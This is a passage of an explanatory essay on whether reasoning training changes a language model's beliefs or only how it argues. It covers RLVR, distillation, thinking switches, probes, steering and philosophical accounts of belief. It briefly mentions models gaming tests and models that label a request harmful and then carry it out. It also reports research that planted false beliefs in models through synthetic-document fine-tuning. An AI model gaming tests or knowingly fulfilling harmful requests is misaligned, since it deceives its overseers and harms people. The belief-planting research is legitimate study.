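# Does reasoning training change what a language model believes, or only how it argues?

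## How reasoning models and their thinking switch are made

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out lengthy reasoning before it answers. Researchers disagree about whether this training changes the model's beliefs, values and behavior, or only supplies arguments for answers it would have given anyway.

A model's thinking trace is the text it writes between the question and the final answer. Reasoning training is any training that makes a model write one, whether through reinforcement learning, imitation of another model, or both. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka, in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, credits OpenAI's o1 with making reasoning models popular. About four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1 and published its training recipe. Most language models now go through similar training.

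### Pretraining and instruction tuning

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, developers run it over a very large amount of text. At each position, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the token that came next slightly more probable. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3-Base, the base for its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books, according to its report *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). A model learns most of what it can state about the world at this stage, along with the conflicting opinions of the people who wrote the text.

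DeepSeek's researchers point out that the raw model's training data included a lot of mathematics and code, and that some of the web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models. The model had therefore seen plenty of step-by-step reasoning before any reasoning training began.

A raw model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Developers fix this with instruction tuning, in which they train the model to reproduce good responses to a set of prompts (supervised fine-tuning). Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually follows. Human raters compare responses, and developers train a second model (the reward model) to predict the raters' preferences. They then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. This stage directly affects the model's opinions and manners, because the raters can see and judge them.

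The starting model is the model before reasoning training. It can be a raw pretrained model or an instruction-tuned one.

### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) needs problems whose answers a program can check, such as an equation with a definite solution or a coding task with tests. The model writes several responses to each problem, the program scores them, and training makes the rewarded responses more probable.

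DeepSeek did this with an algorithm called group relative policy optimization. For each question the current model writes a group of responses, and response *i* earns a reward *r*ᵢ. The algorithm then computes the response's advantage, which measures how much better it did than the rest of its group:

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

If two of eight responses are correct, and a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the population standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each correct response then gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. Training raises the probability of the tokens in the two correct responses and lowers the probability of those in the other six, in proportion to these advantages. If only one of the eight were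 correct, its advantage would be about +2.65, so a rare success counts for more. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

Training limits each update in two ways. The algorithm stops rewarding further change once a response's probability has moved too far in one step, and a small penalty discourages drift from a reference copy of the model. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, DeepSeek's first experiment of this kind, the developers replaced the reference copy with the latest version every 400 steps, so the model could move far from where it began over the 10,400-step run.

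R1-Zero isolates the effect of RLVR unusually well, because DeepSeek skipped instruction tuning and applied RLVR to the raw model. Each training step used 32 questions, with 16 responses to each. Accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard school competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The responses grew steadily longer and began to include checks and fresh starts that the developers had not explicitly taught.

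R1-Zero's training used two equally weighted rewards, one for a correct final answer and one for keeping the working inside the proper markers. Neither scored the facts a response asserted along the way or any opinions it contained. A trace that gave the wrong date for a theorem but reached the right number would receive the same reward as one without the error.

No reward judges the trace, but the advantage applies to the whole response, so the update changes the probability of everything in it, including the trace. Raschka's claim that DeepSeek did not use the trace for updating the model at all is therefore too strong. If an assertion appears equally often in correct and incorrect responses, the increases and decreases in its probability roughly cancel, because the advantages in a group sum to zero. An assertion gains probability if it helps the model reach correct answers or merely tends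 to accompany them. RLVR can therefore change what a model asserts, but only by rewarding success on checkable problems.

Reasoning training doesn't need many problems. Alibaba's Qwen team used 3,995 for the reasoning stage of its Qwen3 models, and 170 training steps raised the largest model's score on the same mathematics competition from 70.1% to 85.1% (*Qwen3 Technical Report*, 2025). Researchers disagree about whether such training adds abilities or brings out ones the starting model already had, as Hu, Gu and colleagues recount in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026).

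Finished products go through more training than RLVR. To make DeepSeek-R1, the company first fine-tuned the raw model on thousands of examples of readable, conversational thinking, then ran RLVR with an extra reward for keeping the trace in one language. It then fine-tuned the model on a larger set of samples, some of them unrelated to reasoning. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) gives the size of this set as about 800,000. A last round of reinforcement learning ran for 1,700 steps, and the company added reward models for helpfulness and safety in the final 400. The helpfulness model scored only the final summary, while the safety model scored the entire response, including the trace.

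That last round raised the AIME mathematics score only from 78.1% to 79.8%. It raised the score on AlpacaEval, where a judge model chooses between rival replies, from 62.1 to 87.6. Differences in opinions or refusals between DeepSeek-R1 and its starting model may therefore come from this preference training, so R1-Zero is the better guide to what RLVR does alone.

### Distillation

Developers make many reasoning models by distillation, without large-scale RLVR. They train a model (the student) to imitate thinking traces written by another model (the teacher). DeepSeek made its smaller R1 models this way, as the Qwen team did six of its Qwen3 models. In the Qwen3 procedure, the student first imitates responses that a larger Qwen3 model wrote, some with thinking and some without. It then writes its own responses, and training moves its next-token probabilities closer to the teacher's. The team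 reports better results than with its full training pipeline, in a tenth of the computing time.

For beliefs and values, training a student model to imitate a teacher's reasoning traces is very different from training it against a checker. The student learns to imitate the whole trace, including any facts and opinions in it, so it can pick up the teacher's views on subjects that no checker covered. Qwen3-8B, which researchers often experiment on, was trained this way.

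Even the large Qwen3 models learned partly by imitation. Before reinforcement learning, the Qwen team fine-tuned them on traces from an earlier reasoning model, QwQ-32B, after discarding traces with wrong answers, obvious guesswork or a mismatch between the thinking and the summary.

### One set of weights, two modes

DeepSeek-R1 had no built-in way to turn thinking off and produced long traces even for trivial requests. Developers later built hybrid models, in which one set of weights can answer with thinking on or off. According to *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the usual method combines control tokens in the prompt with supervised fine-tuning.

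To give Qwen3 its thinking switch, for example, the team took the model after reasoning RLVR and fine-tuned it on a mixture of thinking and non-thinking examples. The model wrote the thinking examples itself, and a filter selected which to keep. Each has a trace before the answer, while the non-thinking examples have an empty trace there. A short flag in the user's message marks which kind each example is. When a user later turns thinking off in the settings, the software starts the model's reply with an empty trace, and the model goes straight to the answer, as it did in training. The markers around the trace confer no ability of their own, and Raschka expects that a model trained without them would score about the same.

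Turning thinking off doesn't change a hybrid model's weights, so the model still carries the effects of reasoning training and can differ from its starting model in many ways. Wang and colleagues even found reasoning appearing in the non-thinking mode. Comparing the same model with thinking on and off therefore measures the effect of the trace on a given occasion, while measuring the effect of training requires comparing the model before and after it.

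The reasoning trace greatly improves the largest Qwen3 model's scores in mathematics, programming and logic puzzles, but makes much less difference on some tests of knowledge and of following instructions. The model scores 85.7% on the AIME 2024 mathematics problems with thinking on and 40.1% with thinking off. The corresponding scores are 70.7% and 35.3% on the programming problems of LiveCodeBench, and 80.3% and 37.7% on the logic puzzles of ZebraLogic. On MMLU-Redux, a broad test of academic knowledge, they are 92.7% and 89.2%, and on a test of following instructions they are 83.4% and 83.2%.

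Other developers have achieved the same result with different methods. The *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) describes averaging the weights of an instruction-tuned model and a reasoning model. The merged model performed reasonably well but sometimes mixed up the two modes in its output and left reasoning traces unclosed, so the developers had to fine-tune it further on both kinds of response. For its V4 models, DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for three levels of reasoning effort and distilled them into one.

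Models also need training to follow graded effort levels. For its model Inkling, the company Thinking Machines Lab stated an effort level in the prompt during reinforcement learning and penalized every token. Raschka thinks the penalty was higher at low effort. A token budget can be a cruder control. With Qwen3, the software cuts the trace off at a chosen length and inserts a sentence saying that time is short and the model must answer now. The Qwen team found that the model could answer from unfinished thinking after learning the two modes, although they had never trained it to do so.

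The method used to remove a model's reasoning trace can affect its accuracy. *S1Arena-MM* (2026) compared the official setting for turning thinking off with a prompt that indicates thinking will follow but then supplies an empty trace. For the models where these two prompts differ, including Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma 4, accuracy on images and video was 2.0 to 6.4 points lower with the empty trace.

### Which current models can run without thinking

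Providers offer the switch as an on/off flag, a scale of effort levels or a token budget. DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* documents a flag that is on by default, along with effort levels. OpenAI uses a scale from "none" to "max", though each model accepts only part of it. Microsoft's *ReasoningEffort type* dates the "none" setting to GPT-5.1, where it was the default. The newest OpenAI models reject that setting. Google's Gemini 2.5 models take a token budget, and setting it to zero on Gemini 2.5 Flash turns thinking off. The later Gemini models in Google's *Gemini thinking* use levels instead. Some offer a "minimal" level, but Google warns that this does not guarantee that thinking is off.

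Anthropic's *Thinking* gives the rules on thinking for each Claude model. For the Qwen models, the evidence comes from *Beyond Correctness* (2026) and *S1Arena-MM*, which tested them with thinking on and off. The hosting company Tinfoil lists two more Chinese models, Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3, as always reasoning. The following describes the models as of December 2026.

| Developer | Thinking can be off | Thinking stays on |
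|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 5; Claude Opus 5 and Haiku 5.5, at high effort or below | Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash; Gemma 4 (open weights) | Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 3.8 Flash |
| DeepSeek | V4 Flash and V4 Pro | |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.5, Qwen3.6, Qwen3.7-Max and Qwen3.8-27B | |
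| Moonshot and Z.ai | | Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3 |

Claude Sonnet 5.5 fits neither column. It does not accept the off setting, but another setting removes the thinking before the reply. In a conversation without tools, this leaves only the answer.

The strongest closed models no longer allow a comparison between thinking on and thinking off, so anyone who wants to make it has to use open-weight models or older and smaller closed ones. Even with thinking on, a model may not produce a trace. According to Anthropic's *adaptive thinking*, Claude may skip thinking on a request that looks easy. The traces of closed models are also hard to study. Anthropic returns at most a summary written by a different model, Google also returns summaries, and OpenAI keeps the raw reasoning hidden. DeepSeek returns the trace itself.

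### Pass@k, probes and steering

Three measuring tools recur in the research. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of *k* sampled answers to a problem is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while a large *k* shows whether a model can reach the answer at all. To estimate it, researchers draw *n* samples, with *n* at least as large as *k*, and count the number *c* that are correct. The unbiased estimate for one problem is

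pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of *k* samples that contain no correct answer. With the eight responses from before, two of them correct, pass@1 comes to 1 − 6/8 = 0.25 and pass@4 to 1 − 15/70 ≈ 0.79. The obvious shortcut, 1 − (1 − 0.25)⁴, gives 0.68, and on average it comes out too low. A benchmark score is the mean of these estimates over all its problems.

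As a model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, called activations. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a piece of information from the activations, such as whether the answer the model is about to give is correct. The most common kind, a linear probe, takes a weighted sum of the activations and compares it with a threshold. If the probe succeeds on examples it was not trained on, the information is present in that layer, though the model may not use it.

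Steering tests whether a model uses a particular direction in the space of its activations. Researchers find a direction, often by subtracting the average activations on one set of texts from the average on another, and add a multiple of it to the activations while the model is running. If the behaviour changes, the direction has some causal effect on it. Hu and colleagues cite studies that used steering to make reasoning models reflect more or less on their own work. In one of the studies they review, adding too large a multiple sent the model back to its original behaviour, so a failed attempt at steering is weak evidence that a direction does nothing.

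## What a changed belief would be and how to test for it

Whether reasoning training changes a model's beliefs depends partly on what a belief is. Philosophers use the word for the attitude of taking something to be true, whether or not the person is thinking about it at the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) contrasts two main accounts. On the representational account, someone who believes that garden snails are hermaphrodites has stored a representation of that fact and can recall it when it matters. On the dispositional account, whether someone believes this depends on how they act or would act, for example whether they would answer questions about snails correctly and show surprise at contrary evidence. Internal processes matter on this account only because they produce that pattern of behavior.

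Goldstein and Levinstein apply both accounts to language models in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, looking separately for internal representations and for dispositions to act.

### Four senses of belief

Researchers who write about a model's beliefs are usually measuring one of four things. The simplest is what the model asserts, meaning the answer it gives to a question on one occasion. Assertions are easy to collect, but a prompt can easily change them, so a changed assertion doesn't always mean a changed belief. For example, if a user tells a model to play a medieval astronomer, it will say that the Earth is at the centre of the universe.

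A stricter measure is what the model keeps asserting when the question is reworded, the options are reordered or its answer is challenged. If training changes the answer to one phrasing but not to ten others, it has changed a response to a prompt, which is too little to call a changed belief.

Researchers can also use a probe to read the model's activations. The probe may show that the network separates true statements from false ones even where its answers don't. Finally, researchers can study which claims the model relies on when it writes code, uses a tool or makes a plan, including when nobody has asked about them.

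These measures can disagree, as Slocum, Minder and colleagues found in *Believe It or Not* (2025). They planted false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, such as that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. In one method, they put the claim in a persuasive system prompt. In another, they fine-tuned the model on 40,000 synthetic documents written as if the claim were true, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

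With the system prompt, the model used most of the false claims in related tasks, and probes trained on ordinary true and false statements classified the claims as true. But the model often abandoned them when a second model argued against them over four turns. The fine-tuned model usually kept defending them, and sometimes tried to convince the second model. Fine-tuning worked less well for absurd claims. After fine-tuning on the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, the model used that law to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. A model can therefore appear to believe a claim, judging by probes and its actions, but abandon it after a short argument.

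A model might keep asserting a claim when challenged only because it is role-playing someone who believes it. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that current measures can't distinguish this role-playing from belief. The post suggests that testing with harmful beliefs would be slightly better, because a model might refuse to role-play those.

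### Standards for a belief inside the network

A probe can pick up something that coincides with truth, such as whether a statement is widely believed or easy to check online. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four standards that a representation should meet to count as a belief.

Accuracy requires the representation to be mostly right on questions whose answers the model should have learned. Coherence requires it to fit together logically. If it marks "Paris is in France" as true, it should mark "Paris is not in France" as false, mark paraphrases the same way, and work for compound sentences. Uniformity requires the same method of reading the representation to work across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers. Use requires the model to rely on the representation when producing output. Researchers can test for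 use by altering the representation. In Herrmann and Levinstein's toy example, they shift the representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false and check whether the model then recommends taking a newspaper out in the rain.

A representation can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree, and no single standard is enough. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier examined probes that scored above 80% on a set of common facts with no negated sentences. When they added negated sentences, accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. The probes had detected something that correlated with truth only in the original sentences.

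Later results are more encouraging. *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (Mendozza and Søgaard, 2026) tested models against all four standards. Large models did well on accuracy, but coherence was only moderate. Steering along the probes' directions reliably changed behaviour, and probes trained on varied data found directions that worked across subjects. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) gives a more specific example of use. Models tended not to retract wrong answers that their activations represented as true, and steering those activations changed whether they retracted. Fine-tuning made these representations more accurate and retractions more frequent, so training can change a belief in this sense.

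Failing to find a belief with a probe is weaker evidence than finding one. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) trained probes on DeepSeek-R1's activations to predict its final answer to multiple-choice questions. An attention probe, which can combine information from many tokens, reached 88% accuracy. A linear probe reached 32%, hardly better than the 28% of a control trained on random labels. Anyone who had tried only the linear probe might have concluded that the activations held no information about the final answer.

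Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that probes are too coarse to tell belief from acceptance, which is treating a claim as good enough to act on without necessarily believing it. For example, a defence lawyer may accept a client's innocence for the length of a trial. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same across contexts, while acceptance varies with the stakes. Friedman and Duede therefore want researchers to vary both the evidence and the stakes and observe what the model does. The distinction matters for thinking traces because a model may adopt an assumption there only to work out its consequences.

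Herrmann and Levinstein also distinguish two ways for a model's beliefs to change over time. Training can change them by changing the weights, or the model can take in something new during a single conversation while its weights stay fixed. The four standards apply at one moment, and Herrmann and Levinstein hesitate to demand any consistency across changes in the weights. Within a conversation, the standard Bayesian rule would be

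*P*₁(*H*) = *P*₀(*H* | *E*)

where *P*₀(*H*) is the believer's earlier confidence in a claim *H*, *P*₁(*H*) the later one, and *E* everything learned in between. A thinking trace fits this rule badly. The model gets no new evidence from outside while it thinks, so an ideal Bayesian, who has already drawn every consequence of what they know, would finish with the same beliefs they started with. Thinking can change a model's answers only because the model, like a person, has not worked out everything that follows from what it has stored.

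### Beliefs as dispositions

Schwitzgebel (2000), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, treats beliefs much like personality traits. To believe there is beer in the fridge is to match, closely enough, a cluster of dispositions that people associate with that belief. The believer will tend to say there is beer if asked, go to the fridge when they want one, feel surprised if it is empty and conclude there is beer in the house. No single disposition is necessary or sufficient. Someone with only some of them is in between believing and not believing, and Schwitzgebel thinks there is often no further fact about whether they believe it.

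A missing disposition doesn't always count against a belief. For example, Joe may believe he has beer but be too stingy to admit it to his guests. Schwitzgebel calls this an excusing condition, since Joe would behave like a believer if the guests left.

This account includes dispositions to have conscious experiences, such as feeling surprised. Schwitzgebel's *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"* offers a substitute for AI systems that leaves consciousness out, written as "belief" with an asterisk. A language model believes a claim in this sense if it consistently states the claim when asked directly, often brings it up where it is relevant, rarely contradicts it or professes ignorance, and draws the obvious conclusions from it when they matter. These tendencies must also stay fairly stable unless contrary evidence comes up.

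In March 2025, Schwitzgebel judged that models met these conditions when the subject was common knowledge, such as the capital of France, but not in general. He asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element lies two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. In a single reply, the model answered iron, then listed the elements in order and concluded that the answer was cobalt. Later models are steadier, at least when someone argues against them. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla, in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, report that Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 resisted attempts to talk them out of their commitments in all five domains tested.

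For a hybrid model, the dispositional account must also specify whether its conditions apply with thinking on or off. A model may meet all of them in one mode and fail several in the other. Such a model is an in-between case, like a person who gets something right on reflection but wrong in a hurry.

### Whether a model has beliefs at all

Some philosophers doubt that the word "belief" applies to language models. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, accepts that people will speak loosely of a model's beliefs but urges caution. In Shanahan's view, the word was originally used for someone who engages with the world, finds something out and adjusts what they do and say. A bare language model does none of this. Less caution is needed as developers add capabilities, and a model with a camera and a robot's body would come closer to the original use.

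A blunter objection is that a language model only predicts the next word and so can't know anything. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses a system's goal with how it achieves it. Natural selection favoured reproduction, and humans still evolved to track the truth in many areas because this helped them reproduce. Similarly, a network trained to predict text might track the truth because this helps it predict.

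Others object that models give different answers to different users, which suggests there are no stable states behind the answers. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) treats this as largely an empirical matter, and the evidence from newer models weakens the objection. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) disagrees with the sceptics and finds that almost all the theories of belief it considers would allow language agents (programs that use a language model to plan and act) to have beliefs. Friedman and Duede see no consensus.

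Researchers can compare models before and after training without first settling whether models have beliefs. Someone who thinks they don't can still test whether reasoning training changed a model's answers, the stability of those answers, its activations or its actions, even if they wouldn't describe the result as a change of belief.

### Three test cases

A model may get a fact wrong when it answers at once and right when it thinks first. Its assertion then isn't stable across the two modes. A probe might or might not find the right answer in the activations before the model thinks, and whether the fact guides the model's actions depends on whether it thinks before it acts. Yet the model must have stored the fact, in the sense that it could reproduce the fact in a context like the one it was trained on.

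Similarly, people sometimes need a minute to recall a name, and most would say they knew it all along. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science calls a belief occurrent when it is at the front of the mind and standing when it isn't. On a representational account, training that makes the model recall the fact reliably makes a standing belief easier to retrieve. Schwitzgebel treats forgetfulness as an in-between case of believing, so on his account the same training moves the model closer to believing the fact.

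The product 347 × 86 is different, because the model has probably never stored it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar sum, 245 + 382 = 627, as one of the indefinitely many things a person could come to believe. The model has to work the answer out, and until it does, its activations may contain nothing for a probe to find except a rough estimate. Once the trace contains 29,842, the model can repeat the number, defend it and use it in the next step, so it may count as a belief in all four senses until the conversation ends and it disappears. Training that improves the model's ability to multiply changes what the model will assert about millions of products without changing any stored belief about them.

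Some reasoning models label a request harmful and then carry it out anyway. Such a model may label the request consistently, and a probe may give the same result. The model may still believe the request is harmful, because a belief guides action only in combination with a goal. Many people smoke, for example, even though they believe smoking is harmful. Herrmann and Levinstein note that an honest model and a deceptive one could hold the same beliefs and behave quite differently.

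Steering can help to separate the explanations. If strengthening the model's representation of harm makes it refuse, then the representation affects its behavior, and the model was giving it too little weight. If the model still doesn't refuse, it may not be using the representation. Training that made a model stop refusing could therefore have changed what the model values without changing its belief about harm, and a questionnaire about harm would not detect that change.

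### Three views of reasoning training

There are three broad views of what reasoning training does. Their names are shorthand for this discussion and not established terms.

- On the elaboration view, training adds verbal argument to prior answers, the answers a model gives when it doesn't think first, and leaves those answers as they were.
- On the access view, training helps the model reach and use what it has already stored. Its answers change, while its stored knowledge does not.
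- On the new-disposition view, training gives the model tendencies that it did not have before.

Different views could be right for different subjects. Training could make a model better at using the mathematics it already knows, lead it to elaborate on its moral opinions, and give it a new habit of gaming tests.

The line between the access and new-disposition views depends on the account of belief. A model that has learned to search its memory before answering has, strictly speaking, acquired a new disposition. If it now reliably gives the right answer, Schwitzgebel's account implies that it has come to believe something it only half believed before. On the access view, only the habit of searching is new, and everything the search finds was already in the model. On the new-disposition view, the model has also acquired leanings that the starting model lacked, which might show up without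 any search.

The case for the elaboration view consists of five premises and a conclusion:

1. Reasoning training leaves the model's stored knowledge unchanged.
2. It adds no abilities, because the starting model could already reach the same solutions, if less often.
3. It leaves the internal features with which the model represents things unchanged.
4. The model settles on its answer before it starts thinking, so the trace comes too late to affect it.
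5. The model's values and conduct stay the same.

Therefore, reasoning training changes only how the model argues.

The premises about knowledge, abilities and features fit the access view and the elaboration view equally well, since a person with the same memory, talents and concepts can still reach different conclusions after learning to think for longer. To rule this out, the elaboration view also needs the claim that answers are settled before thinking. But that claim is about a single occasion in a model that has already been trained. Training could have changed the answer the model settles on beforehand, in which case the belief would be new even though the trace didn't affect the answer.

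The premise about values and conduct is almost the same claim as the conclusion. It can't be inferred from the other premises, because a model could keep all its knowledge and abilities and still start using them for different ends. It needs direct evidence from before and after training.

The elaboration view resembles a theory from the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, who argue that human reasoning evolved mainly to produce arguments that convince others and to evaluate the arguments others make. This would explain why people are so good at finding reasons for what they already think. The comparison with models is loose, because RLVR rewards correct answers rather than convincing ones, and because in Mercier and Sperber's theory good arguments do change listeners' minds.

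### Why the thinking switch can't show what training did

To isolate the effect of reasoning training, an experiment has to include the model from before that training. Asking a hybrid model the same questions with thinking on and off isn't enough, because both modes use the trained weights.

Suppose researchers ask both models whether various actions are acceptable and record how often each endorses them. The following percentages are invented.

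| | Thinking off | Thinking on | Effect of thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 60% | 66% | +6 points |
| After reasoning training | 62% | 80% | +18 points |
| Effect of training | +2 points | +14 points | +12 points |

With thinking off, training raised the endorsement rate by 2 points, from 60 to 62. Turning thinking on raised the rate by 6 points before training, from 60 to 66, and by 18 points after training, from 62 to 80. Training therefore increased the effect of thinking by 12 points.

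Researchers with only the trained model would see the 18-point gap between thinking on and off and might credit all of it to reasoning training, although thinking already added 6 points without that training. They could also underestimate the effect of training. If it had raised both rates by 15 points, to 75% and 81%, the gap would still be 6 points, and comparing thinking on and off would not reveal the large change in the model's verdicts.

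Sampling error matters with differences this small. With 1,000 independent answers behind each percentage, the 2-point shift has a standard error of

√(0.60 × 0.40 / 1000 + 0.62 × 0.38 / 1000) ≈ 0.022

or 2.2 points, so it could easily be chance. The 12-point difference combines the error of all four percentages, about 2.9 points, and is four times as large as that. With only 200 answers each, its standard error would be 6.6 points and the result would be doubtful.

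An advocate of the elaboration view would stress the 2 points, since the prior answers have hardly moved. The 12 points are harder for them to explain. Their best reply is that thinking makes the model commit more firmly to whichever answer it already favoured, which would raise a 60% rate without changing the model's opinion. Researchers could check this on questions where the model usually says no without thinking. If the reply is right, thinking should make yes answers to those questions even rarer.

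The access view holds that training taught the model to bring in considerations it already had. This view fits the numbers more easily, because training barely changed the immediate answers. To confirm it, researchers would have to show that the starting model had those considerations, perhaps by having it read the trained model's traces and checking whether its endorsement rate also rises to about 80%.

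On the new-disposition view, the model has acquired a tendency to endorse these actions when it thinks. The case for this view would be stronger if the shift also appeared with thinking off, or in what the model does when nobody asks for its opinion. These percentages are evidence against a simple elaboration view, but they don't show which of the other two views is right.

Filling in the table with real models is harder. The starting model usually has no thinking mode, so researchers have to prompt it to think step by step, and its traces may be shorter and clumsier than the trained model's. After training, "thinking on" can mean different things, because providers allow different amounts of thinking. If the finished model has also had preference training, the before-and-after comparison will include those effects too.

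An on/off comparison can still answer the narrower question of whether thinking changes a particular model's answers. Slocum and colleagues tested this in Qwen3-32B. They planted six false claims in the model by fine-tuning, then had it think for increasing lengths, up to about 1,200 tokens, with instructions to look for contradictions with other facts it had learned. The extra thinking had almost no effect on how often it endorsed the false claims. They suspect that current reasoning training gives models no incentive to criticize their deeply held beliefs. Their experiment can't confirm this because they didn't run it on a version of Qwen3-32B from before reasoning training.

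Wang and colleagues provide more direct evidence that training on thinking traces affects the answers a model gives without thinking. They fine-tuned three copies of the same 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, one with thinking traces, one with direct answers and one with both. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, the model trained only on direct answers scored 53.1%. The model trained on both scored 77.4% with thinking off and 86.1% with thinking on.

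Turning on thinking therefore raises the hybrid's score by 8.7 points, while even with thinking off it scores 24.3 points higher than the model trained without thinking traces. Much of that advantage probably comes from reasoning that the hybrid wrote out in its answers, which averaged 2,971 tokens, compared with 430 for the other model. On the harder AIME problems, the hybrid with thinking off scored only 5% and the other model 2.3%.

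In a later paper, *Path-Lock Expert*, the same group (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tried to separate the modes by giving each its own feed-forward weights, which make up the part of each layer that processes tokens one at a time. They tested this on a model based on Qwen3-4B, using non-thinking answers to AIME problems. Compared with an ordinary network trained on the same examples, reflective words such as "wait" fell from 6.01 to 0.35 per answer, and average length fell from 8,665 to 4,101 tokens. Accuracy rose from 35.3% to 44.7%.

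This suggests that sharing weights is one reason thinking carries over into the non-thinking mode. But even here the two modes share attention weights that training in either mode updates, and both start from copies of the same instruction-tuned model. Turning thinking off still wouldn't recover the model from before training.

### How much thinking remains when thinking is off

The switch works poorly on some tasks even as a way of removing the thinking. *Thinking Inertia* (Lei, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on yes/no, multiple-choice and open-ended questions. GPT-5.5 judged whether the text each model wrote around its final answer contained an explicit step of inference, not counting restatements of the question or bare assertions. Human annotators agreed with GPT-5.5's judgments 98.8% of the time.

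With thinking disabled, DeepSeek-V4-Flash still wrote out some reasoning in 99.9% of its answers to open-ended questions, which were mathematics problems. Other models did much the same. How often models did this depended heavily on the question format, as the following averages show. The strict instruction told models to give the final answer directly without any reasoning.

| Type of question | Visible inference, thinking off | Visible inference, thinking off and strict instruction |
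|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 5.2% | 0.1% |
| Multiple choice | 45.6% | 5.4% |
| Open-ended | 99.7% | 62.0% |

On the open-ended questions, the strict instruction lowered accuracy by about 15 percentage points on average across the five models whose thinking could be fully disabled. Even with this instruction, only about 40% of responses contained just the answer. Accuracy on yes/no questions stayed near 85%.

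Qwen3-8B's long answers show the same problem. Wang and colleagues found that it averaged 4,062 tokens per AIME problem and scored 24% with thinking off, compared with about 11,400 tokens and 63% with thinking on. An older instruction-tuned model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, averaged 1,729 tokens and never wrote words like "wait". Wang and colleagues also had another model classify the answers three Qwen3 models gave with thinking off, and it labeled at least 92% of them on every benchmark as containing reasoning.

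In mathematics, then, a model still does some reasoning with thinking off, so comparing thinking on with thinking off will usually understate how much reasoning helps. Yes/no questions give a much cleaner comparison. Researchers can often use them to study moral verdicts and opinions, although Lei and colleagues' yes/no questions were about facts.

However, changing a question's format also changes the task. Lei and colleagues rewrote a set of multiple-choice mathematics questions for Qwen3-32B, with thinking off throughout. When they proposed an answer and asked whether it was correct, visible inference fell from 87% to 37%, while accuracy stayed at about 78%. When they removed the options and asked for the answer itself, visible inference was 90% and accuracy fell to 53%. Checking a proposed answer is easier than finding one, so the model had less to work out.

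Researchers can also force an immediate answer by starting the model's reply with the words "The answer is". When Lei and colleagues did this with four models, average accuracy on open-ended questions fell to 32.8%, from 83.8% with thinking off. Some of this drop may come from the unfamiliar format rather than the missing reasoning, since models sometimes left the answer space empty or corrected themselves afterwards, and only the first answer counted. An answer with no visible reasoning also doesn't prove that there was none, because the network may do some reasoning in its activations before it writes the first word.

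## Factual errors: knowledge stored and knowledge reached

The elaboration view assumes that reasoning training leaves a model's stored knowledge unchanged. Even if that is true, the model's factual answers could change a great deal, because a model can store a fact and still fail to produce it when asked. Ordinary benchmarks can't distinguish this failure from never having learned the fact, because they count both as the same error.

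### Encoded facts and known facts

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark, WikiProfile, to tell these errors apart. It uses 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, which developers very probably include in pretraining. Each fact links two things in the order the source text mentions them, such as the band Oasis and the Boardwalk club, where it played its first gig. A direct question gives the first and asks for the second (where did Oasis first play?), while a reverse question gives the second and asks for the first.

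The model answers each question *q* eight times, and another model grades the answers. The score is

*g*(*q*) = *c* / (*c* + *i*)

where *c* is the number of correct answers and *i* the number of incorrect ones. Refusals and partly correct answers don't count. Two definitions follow:

- A model encodes a fact if *g* is above 0.5 on at least one of two tasks that resemble pretraining. Both show the model the original passage up to the point where the answer would appear. In one task it continues the sentence, and in the other it answers a question about the fact.
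- A model knows a fact if *g* is above 0.5 on all four ordinary questions about it. Two are direct and two are reverse, and each pair uses two different wordings.

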